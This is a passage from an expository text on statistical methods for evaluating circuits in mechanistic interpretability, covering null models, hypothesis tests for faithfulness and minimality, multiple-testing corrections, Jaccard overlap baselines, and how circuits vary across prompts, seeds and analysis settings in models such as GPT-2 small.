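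The framework also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. A plain average would then overstate the failure rate, so each result is weighted by its intervention's probability under the original sampling plan divided by its probability under the new one. This keeps the estimate unbiased but doesn't always reduce the number of trials. In one test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, targeted sampling took 131 trials to confirm a high score, compared with 64 for ordinary sampling.

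### Statistical significance and size of effect

A small $p$-value means that a difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, but not that the difference is large. Suppose two circuits' logit differences differ by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts. With 100,000 prompts the standard error is 0.005, so the result is highly significant, although 0.02 is only 0.6% of GPT-2 small's IOI logit difference. With 20 prompts the standard error is 0.34, so even a difference of 0.5, or 14%, would not be significant. Reporting the difference in logits with an interval lets readers judge both its size and its uncertainty.

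To compare two circuits, researchers should run both on the same prompts with the same interventions and analyse the differences in score, which usually vary less than the scores themselves. The type of interval can affect the conclusion. When Asiaee compared two ways of simplifying the digit network, the estimated difference was −0.033. The simple interval (half-width 0.067) included zero, but the betting interval (half-width 0.016) did not.

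Researchers who test many components and report the strongest also need wider intervals, because the strongest result is partly luck. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error probability $\delta$ by the number of tests. For scores between 0 and 1, estimating one head's effect to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 prompts. Estimating the effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small that precisely, with 95% confidence that every interval is correct, takes 1,732.

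The effect of 0.04 for the weakest IOI heads would take more data to confirm. If the effect varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 5,600 prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.02, just enough to distinguish the effect from zero in a single planned test.

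## Does the circuit do better than chance?

An effect can differ reliably from zero and still be no larger than the effect of heads or edges chosen at random. Similarly, a faithfulness score of 60% is good evidence for a circuit if random circuits of the same size score 5%, but not if they score 58%. Researchers check for this by comparing the circuit with a null model, a case in which the claimed mechanism is absent. Different kinds of null model rule out different explanations for a good result.

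| Null model | How to build it | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | Pick the same number of edges at random from the same network | Any circuit of this size would score as well |
| Random weights | Keep the architecture, randomise every weight and repeat the whole analysis | The method finds circuits even in networks that have learned nothing |
| Partly random weights | Keep the trained token vectors but randomise later layers | The result comes from the token vectors alone |
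| Partly trained checkpoint | Repeat the analysis on a copy saved before the behaviour appeared | The result has nothing to do with learning the behaviour |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the right answers among the prompts at random | The method can fit any set of answers, however arbitrary |

A circuit can do better than chance under one null model but not under another. For example, it might be far more faithful than random circuits in the same network, but only as faithful as the circuits that the same discovery method finds in a network with random weights.

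### Random circuits of the same size

Khadka compared circuits for seven tasks in GPT-2 small with random circuits of equal size. On the task of choosing a pronoun to match a name, the selected circuit had 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997. The random circuits had a faithfulness of 0.00 on all seven tasks, the same as an empty circuit.

A circuit can easily outperform a random set of the same number of edges. A circuit with 628 edges contains about 2% of the graph's edges, so the chance that a random one includes every edge of a particular four-edge route is $0.02^4$, or about one in six million. Even edges with high attribution scores may not connect. Makou and colleagues found that in their larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy at sizes where ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. They point out that EAP-IG ranks edges independently, which can leave them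 disconnected. A circuit may therefore beat random edges only because it contains complete paths from input to output, so a fairer null model is a random circuit built from complete paths.

### Three strict tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) builds random circuits this way and uses them in a set of statistical tests. An ideal circuit has three properties: it performs the task as well as the model does, removing it leaves the model unable to do the task, and it has no redundant edges. Each strict test takes one of these properties as its null hypothesis, a statement that the researcher keeps unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. A circuit therefore passes a test unless the data are strong evidence that it lacks that property.

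The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's on one prompt, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon.$$

Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so an ideal circuit should win on 40% to 60% of prompts. They use the binomial distribution to judge whether the observed share of wins is too far outside that range to be due to chance.

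The independence test removes the circuit and examines the rest of the model, called the complement. The test's null hypothesis is that the complement's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the intact model's score. Shi and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect both linear and non-linear relationships. They then shuffle the intact model's scores among the prompts many times to see how large the HSIC gets by chance.

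The minimality test removes one edge from the circuit and records the average absolute change in score. To estimate how much removing a useless edge would change the score, it adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges, and repeats this 1,000 or 10,000 times. The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit's own edge has the larger effect in more than 90% of these comparisons. The circuit fails if the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

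Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. The other four were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, an induction circuit in a two-layer model, and the Python documentation circuit in a four-layer model.

| Circuit | Prompts where it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence ($p$-value) | Minimality |
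|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Always equal | Pass | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Tracr, computing a proportion | Always equal | Pass | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

The last result is unclear because the Python circuit passes the minimality test in the paper's main text but fails it in the appendix, which reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones.

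### What a failed strict test shows

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 3.55 on every prompt where the model scored 3.56 would recover 99.7% of the logit difference, but it would fail decisively because it never beat the model. A circuit that scored 3 above the model on half of the prompts and 3 below it on the other half would pass. The IOI circuit's failure therefore shows that the model usually does better with its other edges than without them, but not that the gap is large or that the circuit contains the wrong edges.

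A circuit can also pass because there were too few prompts. If it wins on 5 prompts out of 20, the $p$-value is about 0.13 and it passes. If it wins on 25 out of 100, the share is the same but the $p$-value is about 0.001 and it fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real differences. One remedy is to reverse the null hypothesis and assume that the circuit differs from the model by more than a tolerated amount. The circuit then passes only if the data rule this out, which is harder with a small sample.

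The independence test has the same weakness. The induction circuit passed with an HSIC of 0.001, while the greater-than circuit failed with one that rounds to 0.000. The induction dataset had only 40 sequences, so the circuit may have passed partly because the sample was small. A circuit can also pass when its complement, the rest of the network, can still do the task without it. For example, if the complement scored exactly 3 on every IOI prompt, its score would be independent of the model's.

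The IOI circuit failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, but this is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result. Shi and colleagues tested each edge without first removing others, so backups could appear to have no effect. They could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

### Comparing with random circuits instead of an ideal

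Shi and colleagues also propose two looser tests in which the circuit only has to beat random circuits. Here the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, so it passes if the data reject it. For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is

$$P\big(F(M, C^*) < F(M, C^r)\big) < 0.9,$$

where $C^*$ is the proposed circuit, $C^r$ is a random one, and $F$ is the average squared gap between a circuit's score and the model's, so lower is better. They drew 100 random circuits, which means that the proposed circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% level.

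The random circuits can differ in size from the proposed one, and larger ones are generally harder to beat. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and Python circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If a circuit needs all of its 200 edges, and a random circuit includes each edge with probability 0.9, the chance that the random circuit includes all 200 is $0.9^{200}$, or less than one in a billion. For a circuit of ten edges, the chance is 35%. A large circuit can therefore outperform bigger random circuits than a small circuit can, even if it is no better as an explanation. Shi and colleagues allow for this by also estimating how often a random circuit contains the whole proposed circuit. If the proposed circuit is the mechanism,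 random circuits should match its performance about as often as they contain it. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the Python circuit did.

Their other loose test, partial necessity, checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from outside the discovered circuit, but the Python circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model.

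When Shi and colleagues used larger random circuits, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when they resampled activations but not when they set them to zero. $F$ measures distance from the intact model, so if removing the IOI circuit leaves the network preferring "John", it ends up further from the intact model than a network with no preference. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with resampling.

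Overall, they find that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. The looser tests are good evidence that the circuits are far from random, but much weaker evidence that a particular circuit is the right one, since a circuit with some wrong or missing edges could also beat 96 random circuits out of 100.

### Testing many parts at once

A researcher who tests enough components will find some that look important by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated this by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations, and asking it what the people were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) for a response, using a threshold of $p < 0.001$ that about eight would pass by chance. Sixteen passed, including several in the salmon's brain.

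After the neuroscientists corrected for the number of tests, no voxels were significant. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, note that people often cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, when its message was that researchers should make this correction. They partly blame the study's only figure, which shows the result before the correction but not after.

Running even a few tests makes a false positive much more likely. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of an experiment with three factors, which has a 30% chance of at least one significant result when nothing has any effect. It involves seven tests (three single factors, three pairs and one triple), and $1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30$. Testing all 144 heads in GPT-2 small at the 5% level would produce about seven false positives if no head had any effect. The Bonferroni correction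 lowers the threshold for each head to $0.05/144$, or about 0.00035. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

### Testing against a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has a similar problem, but that correcting for multiple tests solves only the easy cases. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that explains a system by a mechanism the system is known to lack.

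The researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged each layer's activations over each sentence and extracted the principal components, the directions in which the activations varied most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative at $p < 0.05$, before any correction. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment with some success, although the network had learned nothing.

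The researchers chose not to correct the correlations, and say they wouldn't expect them to survive a correction. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network are harder to judge. Random layers can produce such effects because they scramble the input without destroying all of it. If a review contains the word "wonderful", some trace of the word reaches the later layers, and a probe can use it.

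For these cases, they propose repeating the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network and $T^{(b)}$ is the result for randomised network $b$, the $p$-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where # means "the number of". If none of 20 randomised networks matches the trained one, $\hat p = 1/21$, or just under 0.05. The test is valid for any $B$, but a small $B$ can't produce a very small $p$-value. To test all 144 heads separately with a Bonferroni correction, a researcher would need at least 2,879 randomised networks, and to test all 32,491 edges about 650,000. The method is therefore more practical for a single claim about a whole circuit.

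The researchers tried the test on three kinds of probe, using 100 randomised networks each time.

- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 IMDb sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the randomised networks. The other layers still contain this information, but much of it is already present in the token vectors.
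- **Locations.** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised the layers above them. The vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and 38% remained after the random layers. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones.

These experiments are good evidence that guessing is too weak a baseline for probes, but they don't show how often published circuits would fail a similar test. Applying such a test to IOI would also require choosing $T$ carefully. A random network's logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is close to zero, so computing a circuit's percentage score would mean dividing by a tiny number. There is still reason to run the test, because other researchers have found seemingly meaningful learned features in random networks and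 have fitted high-level algorithms to such networks.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility. The examples in the table apply them to circuits.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, seed or settings, or comes from too many uncorrected tests | A head looks important on 20 prompts but not on 2,000 |
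| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A circuit may contain only attention heads, but the behaviour depends on MLP blocks |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two redundant routes reproduces the behaviour |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A high ablation score serves as evidence that heads copy names |

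The BERT demonstration has estimation error, because nobody corrected for the number of tests. It also has a mismatch, because a successful probe shows that information is present but doesn't show that the network uses it. The paper argues that ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, that null models deal with much of the mismatch, and that non-identifiability is the deepest problem. A null model doesn't solve non-identifiability, because both redundant routes in the table could easily beat a random circuit.

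The paper argues that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. This is its response to the objection that better interpretability methods will fix the failures without a general statistical framework. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, not test them.

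### How much would two random circuits overlap?

Researchers also need a chance baseline when they compare two circuits, for example to see whether two runs of a discovery method agree. They usually measure overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Suppose each circuit has $k$ edges chosen at random from a graph of $E$. Each edge in one circuit has a probability of $k/E$ of being in the other, so on average they share $k^2/E$ edges. The Jaccard index to expect by chance is then approximately

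$$\frac{k^2/E}{2k - k^2/E} = \frac{k}{2E - k}.$$

Two circuits of 200 edges each, chosen at random from the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, share 1.2 edges on average, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.3%. If two circuits of this size share 12 edges, their Jaccard index is 3%. This is ten times the chance level, but 188 of the 200 edges in each circuit are still missing from the other.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the random seed of a discovery method produced circuits that overlapped much more than randomly selected ones would. This shows that the method's choice of edges isn't random, but not that it finds the same circuit each time. Random selection is also a lenient baseline, because a method might select the same influential components for every task. Comparing the circuits with ones for unrelated tasks would be a stricter test.

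The chance level also rises with circuit size. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), EAP-IG needed 4,000 of the 32,491 edges in an ordinarily trained model to reach 90% faithfulness on IOI, and 16,000 to reach 95%. Two random circuits would have a Jaccard index of about 7% at the smaller size and 33% at the larger. An index of 33% means that two circuits of equal size share half of their edges, which is well above chance for 200-edge circuits but no better than chance for 16,000-edge circuits.

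## Do new prompts, seeds or settings give the same circuit?

A circuit that beats random circuits may still be one of many that the same procedure could have returned. Researchers check this by repeating the analysis with something changed and comparing the results. They often call this trying a new seed, after the number that starts a random number generator, but papers use "seed" for three different changes.

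| What the seed changes | Example | What a different circuit would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The draw of prompts | New names and places in the same IOI templates | The sample was too small, or the model handles some prompts differently |
| Random steps in the discovery method | A method that starts from a random selection of edges | The method has not settled on an answer |
| The training run | The same architecture, trained again from new random weights | The circuit belongs to one network, not to the task in general |

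EAP and ACDC have no random steps, so with the same prompts and settings they return the same circuit every time. This consistency is no evidence that they would return the same circuit with other prompts or in a retrained model.

### Reading the Jaccard index

Suppose two circuits have 200 edges each and share 150. Between them they contain 250 different edges, so their Jaccard index is 150/250, or 0.6, although each circuit contains 75% of the other. For two circuits of equal size that share a proportion $s$ of their edges, the index is

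$$J = \frac{s}{2-s}.$$

An index of 0.8 therefore means that they share 89% of their edges, and an index of 0.04 means that they share about 8%.

The index can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 10,000, the index is 0.001, even though the two are compatible. The index also counts all edges equally, so replacing a trivial edge lowers it as much as replacing the most important one.

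### New draws of prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. The researcher averages each edge's effect on the model's output over the sample and keeps the edges with the largest averages, so a different sample may give a different circuit.

They first measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small by patching one edge at a time on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. EAP's estimates varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise to the real differences between prompts.

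The averages can still be reliable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean, and 1,000 prompts gives about 3%. But the selection of edges near the cutoff may be unstable. Suppose a researcher keeps the top 200 edges, and those ranked from 150 to 250 have average scores within a few per cent of one another. A new sample of prompts could reorder all of these and replace many of the last 50 edges in the circuit, while the strongest edges stay in it.

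Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on IOI, the greater-than task and subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb), in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They changed the prompts by bootstrap resampling, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing. The last column shows how often the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Index for GPT-2 small on IOI | Mean circuit error |
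|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.67 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.88 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.89 | 15% |

The averages cover slightly different cases because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. For the five model-task combinations tested under all three changes, the mean indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

The bootstrap figure is surprisingly low, because drawing a new sample of the same size with replacement should change the averages about as much as collecting fresh prompts does. The first two rows should therefore be similar. Méloux and colleagues interpret the gap to mean that circuits are sensitive to sampling noise but fairly robust to changes in the kind of prompt. But the circuits also differed in quality. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and only 15% in the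 experiment with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the size of the dataset or of the circuits.

Circuit size could greatly affect the index. Swapping one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers it to 6/8, or 0.75. In a related experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The index of 0.67 for IOI in GPT-2 small is easier to interpret, because those circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts. It means that two bootstrap samples typically gave circuits that shared about 80% of their edges.

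### Making discovery more stable

Some of the instability comes from the way methods score edges. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's total change in activation by its average gradient over $K$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Wu and colleagues propose a variant, CEAP, that multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during the same step. With $a_k$ and $g_k$ for the activation and gradient at step $k$, the two scores are

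$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

The difference matters when an activation changes most at a point where the output doesn't respond to it. The table adapts an example from their proof, with three steps and two edges whose effects on the output add.

| | Change in activation at each step | Gradient at each step | Actual effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
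|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Edge B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

EAP-IG ranks edge A first although edge B has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance, the quantity that CEAP estimates, always ranks edges correctly when their effects add in this way. The proof doesn't cover the more complicated interactions in a real network.

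To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task, and compared the resulting circuits in four models of about 120 million to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, depending on the model and task. Neither method's circuits were consistently more faithful, which suggests that CEAP did not gain its stability by choosing irrelevant edges.

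Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, leave the discovery method as it is and add a vote.

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, and run the discovery method on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the method selects each component or edge.
3. Include a part if the method selects it in more than a proportion $\tau$ of runs, allowing for sampling error. Leave out all other parts, including those with divided votes.

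The vote limits how much a few examples can matter. If someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples, a run changes only if at least one of those examples escapes deletion. All of them are deleted with probability $p^r$, so a part's share of the vote can move by at most $1-p^r$. A part that starts above $\tau$ therefore keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1-p^r) \ge 0.5$, which gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor.$$

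For IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, so $r$ is 9. Their argument establishes only that each part of the circuit keeps a majority of the vote after up to $r$ edits, which is weaker than their description of the circuit as provably unchanged. One edit could lower a part's share of the vote from 91% to 89%, and someone repeating the analysis with the same $\tau$ would then leave that part out.

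A strong guarantee also requires deleting most of the data. Each IOI run used about five of the dataset's 100 prompts. For the greater-than task, $p$ was 0.99, which guarantees the majority against 50 edits, but each run used only about one prompt.

Anani and colleagues also tested how much the vote's random deletions affect the circuit, using an image classifier and 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran the procedure 40 times with new random deletions, and the circuits for each class had an average overlap of 0.973. This shows that 1,000 votes are enough to produce nearly the same circuit each time. The figure isn't comparable with the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues got by resampling prompts, because Anani and colleagues used the same photographs in every run.

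The same experiments illustrate that a stable circuit can be unfaithful. The circuits for ImageNet classes recognised 95% of the images in their class, compared with 78% for the full network. On photographs that other researchers had chosen because they fool classifiers, the circuits recognised 94% and the network 7%. Anani and colleagues ran each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would have scored 100%. The circuits may isolate useful features, but they don't reproduce the network's behaviour, which includes its mistakes.

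The results for IOI are better. The voted circuit and the EAP-IG circuit both matched the full model's perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same kind. The voted circuit needed only 13% of the edges, which is still about 4,200, while the EAP-IG circuit needed 30%.

### Changing the wording

Changing the names and places in a prompt doesn't change its grammar. To test the effect of changing the grammar, Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from many templates. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

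In one case they swapped the circuits of two prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164, for a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. That prompt's own circuit gave the right form 7 points more, but the first prompt's circuit gave the wrong form 22 points more.

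After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the verb has to agree with a noun seven words back, whereas after "The teachers the parent" it agrees with the noun just before it. It is not surprising that a network handles the two prompts differently, even though a linguist would call both subject-verb agreement. Wu and colleagues conclude that there may be no hope of finding one circuit that covers all of a task, since a task can be worded in endless ways.

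One experiment tested whether training models with mostly zero weights would force different templates to share a circuit, using a task where the model has to close a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the average overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34. But the overlap between different tasks rose too, and ordinary models had a higher overlap between templates, at 0.37 or 0.38.

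Researchers can directly test whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt explains another by running it on the second kind. Measuring the overlap between circuits isn't enough to tell. Rai and colleagues ran this direct test in their study of data-driven circuit discovery. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. For each pair of related variants, they found a circuit on each and tested it on the other, in up to three models.

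| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The objects-in-boxes task gives a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues note that transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may be different mechanisms that partly overlap.

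Their circuits contained 5% of the model's edges, so two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03. The median index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. The index was therefore almost useless for telling whether a pair would transfer one way or both. Even circuits that failed on each other's prompts typically shared about 62% of their edges.

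### The IOI circuit with both names repeated

In Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI circuit, the model detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other. This procedure gives no answer if both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this case by adding "Mary was happy" after the clause about the store, so that both names appear twice before the model answers. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary", but by a smaller margin than before. The paper also includes prompts that mention Mary three times.

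| Prompts | Logit difference of the full model | Original circuit | New circuit | Edges the two circuits share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 (90%) | – | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) | 92% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) | 85% |

The original circuit did much better than the model on the new prompts, so it was no longer faithful. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit's diagram includes a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the second "Mary". When they ablated everything outside the circuit, these heads therefore detected only the repetition of "John", and the rest of the circuit correctly suppressed that name. In the full model, several of these heads divided their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

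To build circuits for the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths. This added 10 edges to the original 110 when "Mary" appeared twice, and 20 when it appeared three times. The new circuits used the same 26 heads. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, but the high overlap is partly a result of their method, which started from the old circuit and only added to it. They checked whether other heads had become important and found no new name movers. They did not report whether any of the original edges had become unnecessary.

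### Why paraphrases can look both harmless and harmful

Méloux and colleagues got an overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, whereas Wu and colleagues found nearly disjoint circuits for some templates. These results can both be true because Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt, while Méloux and colleagues averaged the edge scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit. Averaging can hide differences between the prompts.

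Suppose half the prompts in a dataset depend on one set of 100 edges and the other half depend on another 100, with no edges in common. Circuits for two prompts from different halves have an index of 0. But a 200-edge circuit based on average scores would include both sets. A second dataset with the same two kinds of prompt, even mixed 40:60, could give the same 200 edges, so the circuits for the two datasets would have an index of 1.

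Rai and colleagues show that averaging can combine mechanisms in this way. They mixed addition problems with questions about objects in boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The combined circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for addition alone fails on boxes. Of the combined circuit's edges, 28% were in both of the circuits found for each task separately, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the boxes circuit, and 2% were in neither.

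The tasks also differed. Méloux and colleagues' paraphrase figure excludes subject-verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between the two groups of templates. Wu and colleagues report that circuits depended on the template for IOI too, but that evidence is weaker because their IOI circuits for GPT-2 small missed the level of faithfulness they required on the other tasks, even with 6,000 edges each.

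### Changing the settings

Two researchers with the same prompts can still choose different metrics, replacement values and thresholds. Méloux and colleagues varied several such choices at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. About half of those appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80%. The circuits therefore all came from a small part of the network, but the seven most common edges were too few to make a circuit.

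Some of their most striking figures come from very small circuits. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit with an index of only 0.071 against the most typical circuit. The two circuits had nine and six edges and shared one. Both disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so neither was a plausible explanation in the first place.

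Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a much larger test of settings, again on IOI in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who relied on a circuit would file the same statement. The study combined seven discovery objectives, seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt formats and five seeds, which here determine which prompts are used. Mahale took every option from published work and registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

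One of the seven objectives crashed on every run because of an error in the software library. That left 15,840 specifications, and in 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a statement about where in the network it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). The table shows how often two specifications led to different statements.

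| Pairs of specifications compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs that use the same metric | 59.4% |
| All pairs, with size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Pairs with equally large circuits, and size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| The same comparison for random circuits | 38.2% |

The choice of metric mattered most. Fixing it reduced disagreement by 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 points at most for any other single choice and only 0.1 points for the seed. The draw of prompts therefore adds little to the disagreement that the other choices already cause, but new prompts may still change the circuit. The statements are also coarse, so a circuit could lose many edges and still lie mainly in the late layers.

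### How much of the disagreement is about size?

Mahale reports a median Jaccard index of 0.04 between circuits, which is low mostly because the circuits differed so much in size. They ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. In about 47% of the pairs, one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so the index could not have been higher than 0.04 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

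Differences in circuit size also explain much of the disagreement between statements. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", at 41%, followed by "late layers, sparse", at 28%. Mahale calls these contradictory. But all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same statement, apparently the first one, judging from the counts, while the second describes circuits with few components. Many of the apparent contradictions are between a circuit that includes a large part of the network and one with a few edges near the output. Mahale acknowledges that size distorted several of the pooled results, and reports that holding it fixed reduces disagreement more than fixing any of the planned choices.

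The 27.1% figure is therefore the fairest measure of how often analysts would disagree about location, but it averages over very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 edges or more never led to different statements. Among smaller circuits, 34% to 58% of equal-sized pairs did when the statement also mentioned the number of components. Up to 200 edges, random circuits usually led to different statements more often than discovered circuits of the same size. Larger random circuits touch nearly every component and so almost always lead to the same statement, which makes them a poor comparison.

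Mahale also tested whether circuits with different edges behave alike. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, compared with about 59.7% expected by chance given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

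That argument is weak for the smallest circuits, which were right on only about 51% of prompts, because circuits that hardly do the task can't be rival explanations of how the model does it. These circuits had just 10 edges and made up a third of the total. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even at sizes where the circuits were right about 95% of the time, so the accurate circuits also tended to fail on different prompts.

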